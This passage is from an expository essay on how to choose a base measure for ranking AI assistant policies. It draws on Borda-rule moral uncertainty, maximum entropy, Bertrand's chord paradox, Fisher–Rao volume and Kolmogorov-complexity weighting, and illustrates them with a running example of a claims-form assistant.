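Ethics has a close parallel. The philosopher William MacAskill asked what a person should do when unsure which moral theory is right, if the theories only rank the options and don't measure how much better one is than another. His answer was the Borda rule, with theories in place of voters. An option gets one point from each theory for every option ranked below it, and the points from each theory are weighted by the person's confidence in that theory.

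Suppose Nadia is deciding what to tell a friend who has a terrible haircut. She is 70% confident in a theory that ranks telling the truth first, changing the subject second and lying third. She is 30% confident in another that ranks changing the subject first, lying second and telling the truth third. The truth scores 0.7 · 2 = 1.4, and changing the subject scores 0.7 · 1 + 0.3 · 2 = 1.3, so she should tell the truth. Now she remembers that she could lie either in person or by text, and the two lies rank equally in both theories. With four options, the truth scores 2.1 and changing the subject scores 2.3. She should now change the subject, only because one option has been split into two.

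In the 2014 interview *Will MacAskill on normative uncertainty*, Muehlhauser asked MacAskill about this problem. The remedy, which MacAskill credits to Owen Cotton-Barratt, is to put a measure over the options and score each option, under each theory, by the total measure of the options below it. If truth, evasion and lying each have measure 1/3, the two kinds of lie get 1/6 each, and truth wins by 0.47 to 0.43 however finely Nadia divides up her lies. Alamdari and colleagues use the same sum of ranks when they apply the Borda rule to policies. Candidates come in natural units, unlike options and policies, and MacAskill suggested that voting theorists hadn't thought of using a measure because it seems obvious that every candidate counts the same.

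MacAskill left the choice of measure open, with maximum entropy and the length of an option's shortest description among the possibilities, but preferred to rely on an intuitive sense of size. By that sense, drinking tea tomorrow takes up more of the space of possibilities than drinking it left-handed at three o'clock. Intuition may be good enough for that comparison, but it is unlikely to be good enough for policies, because two natural-seeming descriptions of the claims form disagree by a factor of about 2,400 on the share of policies that succeed more than 10% of the time.

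Muehlhauser also reports MacAskill's warning about scoring options against everything possible instead of just the available alternatives. For example, a hundred people might choose between two assistants by adding up each assistant's rank among all possible policies. Ninety-nine of them rank the first at 0.905 and the second at 0.900, and one person ranks them at 0.35 and 0.95. The ninety-nine differences add up to 0.495, while the one person's difference is 0.6, so the second assistant wins because of one person's preference. MacAskill thought results like this look wrong, as though the method added strengths of preference that the orderings don't contain.

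### Tarsney's objections

Tarsney (2017), in *Rationality and Moral Risk*, makes that complaint about the Borda rule in general. If a theory gives only an order, there is no reason for the third option from the bottom to score exactly twice as much as the second. Elections provide a rough justification, because voters have strengths of preference that the ballot doesn't record, and the number of candidates between two others may be a fair guide to how far apart they are. A purely ordinal theory has no hidden strengths to estimate. Tarsney thinks MacAskill's treatment of ties makes the problem plainer, because it rescales each theory's scores to have the same variance, and an ordering doesn't have a variance.

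A base measure provides an answer of sorts. The third option from the bottom scores twice as high if twice as much of the space lies below it. But this is a reason for the higher score only if the amount of space below an option matters morally, so the measure has to justify the scores as well as stop Nadia's two lies from counting double. Tarsney set the measure aside in the thesis as a complication, and later objected to it too, because there may be no natural measure that keeps irrelevant facts about the situation from affecting the verdict. For example, giving the claims assistant two equally good ways to announce a success lowered its rank by volume from 65.1% to 30.3%.

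A rule that uses less information can do without a measure. Tarsney considers choosing the option most likely to be permissible. This rule doesn't count the options ranked below that one, so dividing those options more finely makes no difference. But Tarsney rejects it as a general method because of cases like the following. Alice is 51% confident that only pleasure matters and 49% confident that beauty matters as well. She can produce either 100 units of pleasure or 99 units of pleasure and 1,000 of beauty. Under this rule, she should give up all the beauty for one more unit of pleasure, because the pleasure-only theory is two percentage points more likely. Tarsney prefers to combine the theories that share a scale first, and then use each group's verdict as a single input to a cruder rule.

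*Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) kept the Borda rule as the default for theories that only rank options. Its case for the rule rests on general conditions and doesn't mention hidden strengths. One condition is that becoming more confident in a theory should never make the verdict worse by that theory's standards. Another is that if, in every pair of options, each is equally likely to be the better one, then all the options are equally appropriate. Among rules that award points by position, only the Borda rule meets the second condition.

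This partly answers the charge of arbitrariness, but it doesn't help us choose a measure, because both conditions still hold if some options carry more weight than others. When every pair of options is evenly matched, each comparison contributes nothing, whatever its weight, and an option that a theory ranks higher always has at least as much weight below it. Equal weights come in earlier, when the rule awards points by position and so counts each option as one place.

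Nehring (2018), in *Ordinally Efficient and Reliable Social Choice*, describes a family of rules that average an option's support in head-to-head comparisons. The Borda rule is the one that weights all the comparisons equally. Nehring considers equal weights unreliable because near-copies of an option can change the result, and proposes weights that depend on the voters' preferences. For policies, this would mean deriving the base measure from what the stakeholders want. The idea is attractive, but Nadia's rank for the same behaviour could then change if Ben's preferences about lunch changed.

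The precedent may also not fit. Stakeholders with reward functions have strengths of preference, even if nobody can compare one person's with another's, and MacAskill and colleagues reject the Borda rule for theories of that kind. In their example, a person is equally confident in two theories. One values three options at 10, 9 and 0, and the other values them at 0, 90 and 100. The Borda rule gives all three options the same score, although the second is nearly the best by both theories. MacAskill and colleagues would instead rescale each theory's values to have the same variance and then add them up, which picks the second option.

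In Alamdari and colleagues' setting, this would replace ranks with rescaled returns. It would still require a base measure, because a variance is a weighted average over the options. In the example, one unit on the first theory's scale is worth ten on the second's, but only about 8.8 if we divide the third option into two equally good versions and count each in full.

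## Can maximum entropy choose the measure?

The physicist E. T. Jaynes thought that two people with the same information should assign the same probabilities, and he looked for a formal rule that would make them do so. In *Prior Probabilities*, Jaynes (1968) recommends the principle of maximum entropy, which is to choose the distribution with the highest entropy among those that fit what we know. Entropy measures how uncertain a distribution leaves us, so the result should assume as little as possible beyond the known facts. If this worked for policies, we could calculate the base measure instead of stipulating it.

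Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, defined entropy in 1948 in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*. If the possibilities have probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the entropy in bits is

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + … + pₙ log₂ pₙ).

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit and a fair die 2.58 bits. A coin that always lands heads has an entropy of 0, because its result is certain.

Suppose a shop sells many models of phone assistant, and each model does the same thing with every unknown caller. As before, Nadia values putting an unknown caller through at 0, hanging up at 1 and taking a message at 2. A review reports that the models average 1.5 per unknown call on her scale, but not how many models take each action. Many mixtures fit that average, including these three.

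| Put through | Hang up | Take a message | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 50% | 1.00 bits |
| 25% | 0% | 75% | 0.81 bits |
| 11.6% | 26.8% | 61.6% | 1.30 bits |

The mixture in the last row has the highest entropy of any that averages 1.5. When the known facts are averages, the solution always has an exponential form. Nadia's values go up in equal steps, so each percentage in that row is about 2.3 times the one before.

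### What the rule achieves when we know the constraints

Jaynes defends the rule by counting. If the shop sells 100 models, we can count the ways to assign them to the three kinds that produce a given split. A split of 12, 26 and 62, the closest whole numbers to the last row, can arise in roughly 150 million times as many ways as a split of 0, 50 and 50. This ratio grows exponentially with the number of models. So if the review's average is the only constraint on the mixture, and every way of meeting it is equally likely, the real mixture is very probably close to the one with the highest entropy.

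Doyle (1982), in *Why maximize entropy?*, suggests another defence, based on a game with God. God tells us the constraints, we pick a distribution that meets them, and we get a penalty that depends on how badly we guessed. A suitable penalty is −log₂ of the probability we gave to whatever turns up. If we guess the last row of the table, the average penalty is 1.30 bits for any true mixture that earns Nadia 1.5. Every other guess has a higher worst-case average. For example, if we guess 0%, 50% and 50%, the penalty is infinite when a model that puts callers through turns up.

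Neither defence protects us against constraints we don't know about. Jaynes regards this as a strength, because a prediction that keeps failing is a sign that we have left one out. Around 1900, calculations by the physicist Josiah Willard Gibbs, which in effect maximised entropy, gave the wrong heat capacities for real materials. The missing constraint was that atoms can have only certain energies, and Jaynes counts the failure among the first clues to quantum theory.

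Both defences are hard to apply to a base measure for all possible policies. We could find the true mixture of the shop's models by testing them all, but possible policies have no true mixture for us to guess, and no average for a review to report.

### Equal weights, but on which list?

Without constraints, maximum entropy gives every item on a finite list the same weight. This is the principle of indifference again, and it leaves open what belongs on the list. For the ten-page claims form, the assistant ranks at 99.9% with equal weights on the 1,024 deterministic policies, but at 90.9% with equal weights on the eleven endings.

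We can't choose the measure by comparing the two entropies, which are 10 bits for the policies and 3.46 bits for the endings. The first is higher only because its list is longer, and we could lengthen either list as much as we like by splitting its items. For example, we could count a completed claim twice if the assistant can announce it in two ways.

Halpern and Koller's *Representation Dependence in Probabilistic Inference* gives an example with an object of unknown colour. If "colourful" is the only property in our language, maximum entropy gives a probability of 1/2 that the object is colourful. If the language instead has "red", "blue" and "green" as separate properties, and "colourful" means having at least one of them, then seven of the eight possible combinations are colourful, so the probability is 7/8.

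They also prove that this extends beyond maximum entropy. Any method of inference that gives the same answers in every language and ignores irrelevant information can do little more than logical deduction. It can reach only the conclusions that hold for every distribution consistent with the known facts. With no constraints on the base measure, it can conclude only that a policy's rank is between 0 and 1.

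Halpern and Koller argue that our choice of language already carries information, so a method needs to give the same answers only under appropriate translations. We may be happy to replace "colourful" with "red, blue or green", but we have no reason to demand the same answers if someone replaces "red" with "sparrow". This seems sensible, but it doesn't help much with the claims form, because a list of what the assistant would do on each page and a list of how the claim can end are both appropriate descriptions of the same task.

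Real information makes the list matter less. Suppose we split hang-ups in the shop example into polite and rude ones, and Nadia values both at 1. Without the review, the split raises the share of models that hang up from 33% to 50%. With the review's average, it raises the share from 26.8% to 37.5%.

### Entropy depends on the coordinate

For a quantity x that varies continuously, Shannon replaced the sum with an integral over the density f:

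H = −∫ f(x) log₂ f(x) dx.

*A Mathematical Theory of Communication* points out that this entropy, unlike the one for lists, depends on the coordinate. For example, our earlier assistant gets every page right with the same probability p, so it completes a claim with probability p¹⁰. The table compares the entropy of two distributions in both coordinates, p and p¹⁰.

| Distribution | Entropy measured in p | Entropy measured in p¹⁰ | Rank of the assistant |
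|---|---|---|---|
| p uniform | 0 bits | −9.66 bits | 79.4% |
| p¹⁰ uniform | −2.02 bits | 0 bits | 10% |

Each distribution has the higher entropy in its own coordinate. If p is uniform, most success rates are close to 0, so the distribution over success rates is very concentrated and has low entropy. (Entropy can be negative here, because zero is the entropy of a uniform distribution over an interval of length 1.)

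Changing the unit doesn't affect which distribution has the highest entropy. Measuring a cube's side in millimetres instead of centimetres, for example, adds 3.32 bits to the entropy of every distribution. But a change that stretches some parts of the scale more than others can alter which distribution has the highest entropy. This isn't a problem for Shannon's theory of communication, which uses differences between entropies in which the effect of the coordinate cancels, but the effect doesn't cancel when we compare two different distributions of policies.

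Jaynes repaired the formula by deriving it from the one for lists. Imagine covering the scale with more and more separate points, and let m(x) describe how densely they lie around x. In the limit, the quantity to maximise is

H = −∫ f(x) log₂ (f(x)/m(x)) dx.

Without the minus sign, this is the *relative entropy*, or KL divergence, of f with respect to m. A change of coordinate multiplies f and m by the same factor, so neither their ratio nor the answer changes.

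But someone has to supply m. If its total weight is 1, the repaired entropy is never above 0, and it equals 0 only when f is the same as m. So without constraints, the principle returns the measure we put in. Starting with independent uniform page probabilities gives a rank of 99.985%, and starting with occupancy volume gives 65.1%. Jaynes acknowledges that, apart from a constant factor, m is the distribution that describes "complete ignorance", which people had been trying to find since Bayes. He turned to symmetry, a separate principle, to find it.

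Adding a constraint may not help either. Suppose we learned that possible policies complete a claim 1/11 of the time on average. Three of the five measures for the claims form already have this average, so if we use any of them as m, the principle leaves it unchanged. The assistant's rank still ranges from 65.1% to 90.9%, depending on which of the three we start with.

### Bertrand's chords again

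Jaynes's own answer to Bertrand's chord problem, 1/2, came from symmetry and did not involve calculating any entropies. Shackel and Rowbottom (2020), in *Bertrand's paradox and the maximum entropy principle*, found that nobody had worked out whether entropy itself could solve the problem. They tried to give it the best possible chance. To succeed, they argue, the principle needs four things:

- a correct measure of entropy that applies to chords
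- a single entropy for each distribution
- at least one distribution that we can identify as having the highest entropy
- agreement among all such distributions, if there are several, on the probability of a long chord.

They grant the first two, using Shannon's continuous formula, and argue that the principle still fails.

One practical obstacle is that there are infinitely many distributions on chords, and many of their entropies involve integrals with no closed-form solution. We can't calculate all the entropies one at a time, and nobody has found another way to prove which distribution has the highest entropy. Shackel and Rowbottom admit that this isn't conclusive, but a rule for deciding what to believe is of little use if we can't work out the result of applying it.

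Their main argument is that maximum entropy doesn't pick out a single distribution. Infinitely many continuous distributions over chords have infinite entropy, so they all tie for the maximum. If one of them gives long chords a probability above 1/2, exchanging the long chords with the rest produces another that gives them a probability below 1/2. The tied distributions can therefore agree on the probability of a long chord only if it is exactly 1/2.

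The same reasoning applies to any other division of the chords into two groups. Chords shorter than half the triangle's side would also need a probability of exactly 1/2, and so would chords between half the side and the full side. Adding the long chords gives a total of 3/2, which is impossible. Shackel and Rowbottom call this a "revenge paradox", and unlike Bertrand's original it affects only maximum entropy. We could avoid this paradox by excluding distributions with unlimited entropy, but these are the least biased by the principle's own standard. Even if we excluded them, Bertrand's uniform distributions would still tie with one another and give different probabilities.

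Policies have a similar problem. The assistant on hold with an airline stays on the line each minute with probability 0.9. We can replace this probability with the logarithm of the odds, which runs from minus infinity to infinity and is about 2.2 for odds of 9 to 1. If we spread the weight evenly between −k and k on this scale, then as k grows, the entropy rises without limit and the assistant's rank approaches 50%. If we spread it evenly between −k and 2k, the entropy again rises without limit, but the rank approaches 33%. So no distribution has the highest entropy, and choosing distributions with higher and higher entropy doesn't lead to any particular rank.

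A defender of Jaynes can block the revenge paradox by fixing a background measure m with a total weight of 1. The repaired entropy then can't exceed 0, and only m itself reaches that maximum. For anyone who already has a background measure, the paradox therefore seems less damaging than Shackel and Rowbottom suggest, but they are right that it leaves everyone else without an answer.

### Choosing the primary variable

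The most direct reply is to take the coordinate from the question itself. In *Bertrand's Paradox Resolution and Its Implications for the Bing–Fisher Problem*, Chechile (2023) argues that Bertrand asked about the length of a chord, so length is the primary variable and maximum entropy should be applied to it. In a circle of radius 1, lengths run from 0 to 2, and a chord counts as long if it exceeds √3. If length is uniform, the probability of a long chord is 1 − √3/2, or about 13.4%, which is none of Bertrand's three answers. The distributions of other variables, such as the distance from the centre, then follow from the uniform distribution of length.

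This gives a definite answer, but the answer changes if we reword the question slightly. Suppose we ask whether a square built on the chord is larger than a square built on the triangle's side. The answer is yes for exactly the same chords as before, but the question is now about area, which runs from 0 to 4 with a threshold of 3, so the probability is 25%.

The reply works better for policies. A rank compares policies by Nadia's expected return, so that is the natural primary variable. We can't square it or take its logarithm without changing which gambles she prefers. We can change only its unit and zero point, which doesn't affect whether returns are uniform. If they are uniform between her worst and best policies, the claims assistant ranks at 10%, the same as its success rate. In general, a policy's rank is then its return, rescaled so that the worst policy gets 0 and the best gets 1.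 We can calculate that directly from the returns, without a measure on policies.

With several stakeholders, the proposal can be impossible to carry out. Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe each have a different favourite restaurant, and each person's return is the probability that the assistant orders from it. If all three returns were uniform between 0 and 1, their averages would each be 1/2 and add up to 3/2. But the three probabilities add up to 1 for every policy, so their averages must too, and no single base measure can make all three returns uniform.

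We could give each person a separate measure, but then the 1/e guarantee that Alamdari and colleagues proved no longer applies, because it depends on measuring everyone's rank by the same volume. If n people each have a different favourite among n restaurants, somebody's favourite gets at most 1/n of the orders, so that person's rank is at most 1/n.

Parker and Jeynes (2023), in *A Maximum Entropy Resolution to the Wine/Water Paradox*, take a different approach to a related puzzle, in which we know only roughly how much wine there is in a mixture of wine and water. The probabilities we assign depend on whether we are indifferent about the ratio of wine to water or of water to wine. They add information from Benford's law, which describes how often numbers in real data begin with each digit, and get a family of maximum-entropy solutions that they regard as equivalent in information. This may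 remove the contradiction, but it doesn't provide the single measure that a rank needs.

### The most random policy as a baseline

We can also use entropy to pick a single policy, the most random one, and compare the assistant with it. This requires no base measure, but we have to decide what should be as random as possible. On the claims form, we could maximise entropy at each page or over whole runs of the task.

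Maximising entropy at each page gives a policy that gets each page right with probability 1/2, so it completes one claim in 1,024. Maximising entropy over runs makes the eleven possible endings equally likely, so the policy completes one claim in eleven. It must then get page 1 right with probability 10/11, page 2 with probability 9/10, and so on down to 1/2 for page 10. This second policy is also the centroid policy of the occupancy polytope.

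| | Most random at each page | Most random over whole runs |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the choice on page 1 | 1 bit | 0.44 bits |
| Entropy of a whole run | 2.00 bits | 3.46 bits |
| Success rate | 0.098% | 9.1% |
| Success rate of the 10% assistant, as a multiple | 102 | 1.1 |

An assistant that gets 10% of claims through is therefore about a hundred times better than one baseline and barely better than the other. The choice of baseline also affects scores that count a random policy as 0 and a perfect one as 1. The assistant would score 0.099 with a baseline that is random at each step, as in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, and 0.010 with the baseline that is random over whole runs.

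In some tasks the two baselines are the same. Jaynes considers repeated trials where we know only the average number of successes, and shows that maximising entropy over whole sequences of results gives independent trials, as the usual theory assumes. The claims form is different because a mistake ends the run, and half the runs of the page-by-page policy end on page 1. If the assistant kept filling in the form after a mistake, there would be 1,024 possible runs. Making them equally likely would give each page a 1/2 chance of being correct, and both baselines would complete one claim in 1,024. Nadia has no reason to care whether the assistant finishes a form that is already void, but whether it does so changes one of the baselines by a factor of 93.

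The baseline over whole runs also depends on how finely we describe the endings. If the assistant can announce a completed claim with either "Done" or "All finished", there are twelve possible runs, and two of them succeed. The baseline's success rate rises to 1/6, so the 10% assistant is now worse than random. The page-by-page baseline stays at 1/1,024.

A policy can also do worse than a baseline and still rank high. An assistant that completes only 5% of claims does worse than the baseline over whole runs, but it ranks above 74% of the policies if we draw one shared page probability uniformly.

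## Can symmetry or simplicity choose the measure?

Maximum entropy needs a background measure before it can choose anything, and Jaynes hoped to get one from symmetry. *The Well-Posed Problem* (Jaynes 1973) uses *transformation groups*, which are collections of changes that a problem leaves open. If a problem doesn't mention the size of a circle, for example, someone looking at a large circle and someone looking at a small one have the same information, so they should assign the same probabilities. The right answer therefore can't depend on the size.

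Card games work like this. If nobody tells us the order of the deck before the shuffle, the probability of a hand can't depend on that order, so every hand is equally likely. Jaynes thinks this is safer than asking directly which events are equally likely. Our intuitions about events are unreliable, but we can check what the statement of a problem leaves out.

### Straws, darts and sticks

Jaynes applies the method to Bertrand's chords by imagining long straws tossed onto a circle drawn on the floor. Bertrand didn't specify which way the observer faces, how large the circle is or where it lies, so the answer must stay the same when any of these changes. The direction the observer faces doesn't affect the lengths of the chords, but requiring the same answer for every size and position does restrict what the answer can be.

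If the circle's size doesn't matter, the straws that cross a small circle must form the same pattern there as on a larger circle with the same centre, only scaled down. When the larger circle has radius 1, this happens only if the probability that a chord passes within a distance r of the centre is r^q, for some positive number q. A chord is long if it passes within 1/2 of the centre, which has probability (1/2)^q. Choosing the distance evenly gives q = 1, and choosing the midpoint evenly over the disc gives q = 2. Choosing the two ends evenly doesn't fit the formula for any q, so the size requirement rules out that method.

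We can then find q by requiring that the circle's position not affect the distribution of chords. If we shift the circle slightly, the same straws cut it along different chords, with different midpoints. The midpoints have the same distribution in both circles only if q = 1, which makes the probability of a long chord 1/2.

Jaynes and Charles Tyler tested this by tossing broom straws, while standing, at a circle five inches across. They sorted the chords from 128 successful tosses into ten groups by length, and the numbers fitted the prediction very closely. Jaynes doesn't think symmetry forces straws to land this way, since a precise enough machine could produce any pattern. But any other pattern would have to differ between neighbouring circles, and a person who can barely hit a five-inch circle doesn't have the skill to produce such differences consistently.

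Drory (2015), in *Failure and Uses of Jaynes' Principle of Transformation Groups*, argues that the answer comes from throwing straws, not from the symmetries. Suppose we throw darts instead, and turn a straw around each dart until the dart marks the midpoint of a chord. If we then shift the circle, the midpoints stay where they are but the chords change. The same requirement about position now gives q = 2 and a probability of 1/4.

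We can also get 1/3 by spinning a pointer at the centre, walking to the edge in the direction it shows, and spinning it again to choose the direction of the chord. Nothing specifies which way we face before either spin, so all pairs of directions are equally likely, and a third of them give long chords. Drory tested a similar procedure by balancing a pointed stick on the edge of a circle and letting it fall. It fell across the circle in 363 of 700 attempts and made a long chord in 123 of those, or 33.9%. If the probability were 1/2, we would expect about 181 long chords.

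Drory seems right that Bertrand's question doesn't favour any of these procedures. Jaynes's straws do have an advantage, because they land without regard to the circle. The dart-thrower has to turn each straw to suit the circle, and the stick has to start on the circle's edge. If "a random chord" means a line that somebody placed without knowing where the circle was, 1/2 is a good answer. Drory accepts that transformation groups help us find the right distribution once we know the procedure.

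No tossing procedure selects the policy on Nadia's phone, so we can't derive a measure by assuming that the tosser has no skill, or check that measure with 128 tosses.

### Relabelling the actions

Requiring the base measure to stay the same under every redescription of the policies is too strict. Suppose a policy is a single probability p, and we replace p with p². The values still run from 0 to 1, but the range from 0 to 0.5 becomes the range from 0 to 0.25. If both ranges must have the same weight, the values between 0.25 and 0.5 have none. Repeating the argument for other ranges shows that all the weight must lie on exactly 0 and exactly 1. Jaynes suspected that the wine and water puzzle similarly leaves so much open that no answer can satisfy all the symmetries.

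A more modest requirement is that the names of the actions shouldn't matter. When an assistant orders lunch from one of three restaurants that differ in the task only by what people think of the food, swapping the restaurants' names should leave the base measure unchanged. If we count only the policies that always order from the same restaurant, this requirement gives each of the three policies a weight of 1/3.

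Symmetry between the options doesn't determine how much weight deterministic policies should get compared with policies that involve chance. Swapping the options' names can turn "always Thai" into "always Greek", but never into "toss a coin between Thai and Greek".

One family of measures with this symmetry is the symmetric Dirichlet distributions. If the assistant orders from the three restaurants with probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃, the density is proportional to

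(p₁ · p₂ · p₃)^(α−1),

where α can be any positive number. When α is close to 0, nearly all the weight is on policies that almost always order from the same place. When α is 1, the measure is ordinary area. When α is very large, nearly all policies are close to the equal split.

We can do the same for the ten-page claims form if we treat its eleven endings as interchangeable. The table shows how the ranks change with α.

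| α | Equal split, for someone who dislikes one restaurant | Claims assistant with 10% success |
|---|---|---|
| close to 0 | 33.3% | 90.9% |
| 0.5 | 42.3% | 68.3% |
| 1 | 44.4% | 65.1% |
| 3 | 46.8% | 63.3% |
| 100 | 49.5% | 85% |
| growing without limit | 50% | 100% |

The claims assistant reaches 100% in the last row because almost every policy there succeeds 1/11 of the time, or 9.1%, just below the assistant's 10%. All these measures, and any mixture of them, treat the endings alike.

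### Counting behaviours we can tell apart

Information geometry, which applies geometry to probability distributions, gives a way to choose α. It measures the distance between two behaviours by how easily we could use their results to tell them apart.

Suppose we want to estimate, from a log of Nadia's calls, how often her assistant hangs up. Reaching a given precision takes about 25 times as many calls when the true rate is 50% as when it is 1%. With a log of fixed length, we can therefore distinguish more rates between 1% and 2% than between 50% and 51%. The *Fisher information* of a yes-or-no choice with probability p is 1/(p(1 − p)), and the number of distinguishable rates in a short interval is proportional to the interval's length times the square root of the Fisher information.

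If several numbers describe a policy, the Fisher information becomes a matrix F, and each small region is weighted in proportion to its volume times √det F, called the *Fisher–Rao volume*. When scaled to a total of 1, this measure is called the Jeffreys prior. *Statistical Inference, Occam's Razor and Statistical Mechanics* derives this prior by giving equal weight to equally distinguishable groups of distributions.

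The Fisher–Rao volume doesn't depend on the parameterization. If new coordinates stretch a region, √det F shrinks by the same factor, so the region's weight stays the same. The rank of the claims assistant that gets every page right with the same probability p depended on whether we made p or some power of it uniform. By Fisher–Rao volume, using the distribution over endings, its rank is about 52% whichever we use as the coordinate.

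To apply the idea to the full claims form, write q₁ to q₁₁ for the probabilities of the eleven endings. If a small change in policy changes them by dq₁ to dq₁₁, the squared distance is

(dq₁)²/q₁ + … + (dq₁₁)²/q₁₁.

This is easier to picture if we take the square root of each probability. The squares of these roots add up to 1, so the roots are the coordinates of a point on a sphere in eleven dimensions. The Fisher–Rao distance between two nearby policies is twice the ordinary distance between their points, and Fisher–Rao volume is proportional to surface area on the sphere.

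We can draw a policy from this measure by drawing eleven numbers from a standard bell curve, squaring them, and dividing each square by their total. The result has the symmetric Dirichlet distribution with α = 1/2. The success rate s is one of the eleven shares. As *Objective Bayesian analysis of counting experiments with correlated sources of background* (2015) notes, a single share of a Dirichlet distribution follows a Beta distribution. Here it is Beta(1/2, 5), with a density proportional to

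s^(−1/2) · (1 − s)⁴.

The first parameter is the α of the successful ending, and the second is the sum of the α values of the ten failing endings. 68.3% of this distribution's weight lies below a success rate of 10%, so the assistant ranks at 68.3%.

### What Čencov proved

Independence of coordinates can't justify this measure on its own. *A Geometric Formulation of Occam's Razor for Inference of Parametric Distributions* notes that one could define many quantities with this property. *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (2026) likewise points out that every Riemannian metric, a smooth rule for measuring small distances, adjusts correctly when the coordinates change.

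Nikolai Čencov (also spelled Chentsov) found a stronger requirement that singles out the Fisher metric. Suppose the office stamps each completed claim red or blue by tossing a coin. The form now has twelve possible results instead of eleven, but the colour doesn't depend on the assistant, so any two policies should be as far apart as before. The same should hold for any other split in fixed proportions, however many results there are. Čencov proved that the Fisher metric is the only Riemannian metric that meets this requirement, apart from a constant factor, which cancels when we calculate a rank.

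Čencov's original theorem applied only when the list of possible results was finite. Dowty (2017), in *Chentsov's theorem for exponential families*, proved a version for a large class of distributions that includes bell curves. This version requires, among other things, that squared distance grow in proportion to the number of independent observations. The proof then relies mainly on the central limit theorem, because averages of many observations from any distribution in the class approximately follow a bell curve.

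This is a much better reason for choosing a measure than a preference for particular coordinates. But the theorem is about distances between distributions of results. To get a base measure for policies from it, we have to choose which results to observe, then measure sets of policies by the volume that the distance defines.

### More than one Fisher metric for policies

A policy contains a separate distribution over actions for every state, so we must decide how much each state should contribute. Montúfar, Rauh and Ay (2014), in *On the Fisher Metric of Conditional Probability Polytopes*, derive a metric for such objects in three ways. The first averages the states' contributions, the second adds them up, and the third weights each state by a fixed probability of meeting it.

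For a given task these weights are constant, so they multiply every region's volume by the same number and don't change any rank. All three approaches draw the ten page probabilities independently from Beta(1/2, 1/2), which favours values near 0 and 1. On this measure the claims assistant ranks at about 99.9% rather than 68.3%.

The lower figure comes from the approach in *Covariant Policy Search* (Bagnell and Schneider, 2003), which starts from the distribution over whole runs of the task. Each page therefore contributes in proportion to the probability that the assistant reaches it. That probability depends on the policy, so it doesn't cancel. A policy that usually fails on page 1 rarely reaches page 10, so differences there count for little.

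*Geometry and convergence of natural policy gradient methods* describes another version, by Morimura and colleagues, which uses the joint frequencies of states and actions. *The Dually Flat Geometry of Planning as Inference* (2026) explains that this joint version also counts changes in how often the AI visits each state, while the version that weights states by visits does not. There are enough alternatives that *Optimal Rates of Convergence for Entropy Regularization in Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (2024) avoids the name "Fisher–Rao" for its metric on policies.

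Most of this research aims to make AI systems learn faster, so researchers can test a metric by whether it speeds up learning. Bagnell and Schneider report dramatic improvements on some problems. Montúfar and colleagues find in a simple example that learning is fastest with a weighted metric if the weights are well chosen, and conclude that the right metric depends on the problem. There is no comparable test for choosing a base measure.

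### Why should distinguishable behaviours count for more?

Fisher–Rao volume has the advantage of not counting the same behaviour twice. Two settings of a neural network that produce identical behaviour are at distance zero, however far apart their weights are. But the distance reflects how easily two behaviours can be told apart, which may not match how much Nadia cares about the difference. An assistant that leaks her bank details once in a million calls is very hard to tell from one that never does, yet she may care a great deal about which one she has.

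Her preferences already enter through the ordering of policies, but a base measure that ignores them can still let differences she doesn't care about change the rank. If the assistant again has two ways to announce a completed claim, the success rate follows Beta(1, 5) and the assistant's rank falls from 68.3% to 41.0%. Čencov's requirement doesn't prevent this, because it covers a coin toss that the assistant can't influence. Here the assistant chooses the words, and each way of choosing is a distinguishable behaviour.

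The Jeffreys prior in statistics has a similar problem. *Covariant priors and model uncertainty* (2015) shows that adding possible outcomes to a list changes the estimated frequencies of the others, even if nobody has observed the new outcomes. *Bayesian Analysis* recounts that Jeffreys also disliked the result of applying the prior to the mean and spread of a bell curve together.

In *Overall Objective Priors* (2015), Berger, Bernardo and Sun looked for a single prior that works reasonably well for many questions. For a list of k outcomes, their solution is close to a symmetric Dirichlet distribution with α = 0.8/k, so the parameters still sum to 0.8 when the list grows. With this prior, the assistant's rank in the claims form example depends less on the choice of words, but it still falls from about 82% to about 68%.

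They also note that priors of this kind usually depend on which quantity we want to learn about. If Nadia cares only whether a claim goes through, we could ignore all other differences and apply the Fisher metric to success and failure alone. The success rate then follows Beta(1/2, 1/2), and the assistant ranks at 20.5% however many ways it has to announce a success. But this makes the base measure depend on Nadia's interests, so a friend who cares about something else would need a different one.

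Even if everyone shares a single Fisher–Rao measure, Alamdari and colleagues' guarantee that some policy ranks at 1/e (about 37%) or higher for every stakeholder no longer holds. Suppose there are n restaurants, and n people who each dislike a different one. Any policy gives at least 1/n of the orders to some restaurant. For the person who dislikes that restaurant, the policy's rank is at most the share of policies that order from there more than 1/n of the time. By Fisher–Rao volume, that share is 42.3% for three restaurants and approaches 31.7% as n grows. The guarantee depends on Grünbaum's theorem, which is about ordinary volume, and Fisher–Rao volume puts more weight near the edges of the set of policies. This example has only one state, so all versions of the metric agree.

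### Weighting policies by simplicity

We could instead give more weight to simple policies. The usual measure of simplicity is Kolmogorov complexity, K(π), the length in bits of the shortest program that carries out the policy π. Each policy gets a weight of 2^(−K(π)), so each additional bit halves the weight. If no program is the beginning of another, these weights add up to at most 1, and dividing by their total gives a base measure. Policies that no program can carry out get no weight.

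Using program length avoids the problem of coordinates, because a program computes the same policy however we plot it. It also handles infinitely many policies without measuring volumes. But we need to decide what the program takes for granted. If "enter the right information" is a single action, the perfect policy for the claims form is "always take that action", which is very short. If the program has to work out the right information from a pile of receipts, the same behaviour might take millions of bits.

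The AI safety researcher Vanessa Kosoy uses program length to define how intelligently a system pursues a goal. Any behaviour at all is the best possible for some goal, such as the goal of behaving in exactly that way, so the definition has to exclude goals made up to fit the behaviour. Kosoy says that a policy has goal-directed intelligence of at least g if we can find a utility function U and a set of beliefs about the environment such that every policy π′ that does at least as well satisfies

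K(π′) ≥ K(U) + D + g.

D uses the KL divergence to measure how far the beliefs depart from a standard simplicity-weighted set. A goal made up to fit a complicated policy is about as complicated as the policy itself, so g stays close to zero. A high score requires a goal that is easy to state but that no simple policy achieves as well as the one being scored. Kosoy also has versions that count computing time and memory toward a policy's complexity.

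For Nadia's assistant, we already know the goal and the environment, so K(U) and D are fixed. The score then depends on the length of the shortest program that would serve her at least as well. The assistant's own program may be much longer. If the assistant runs on an enormous network but only ever takes messages, a one-line program would serve her just as well, so the assistant's score is low.

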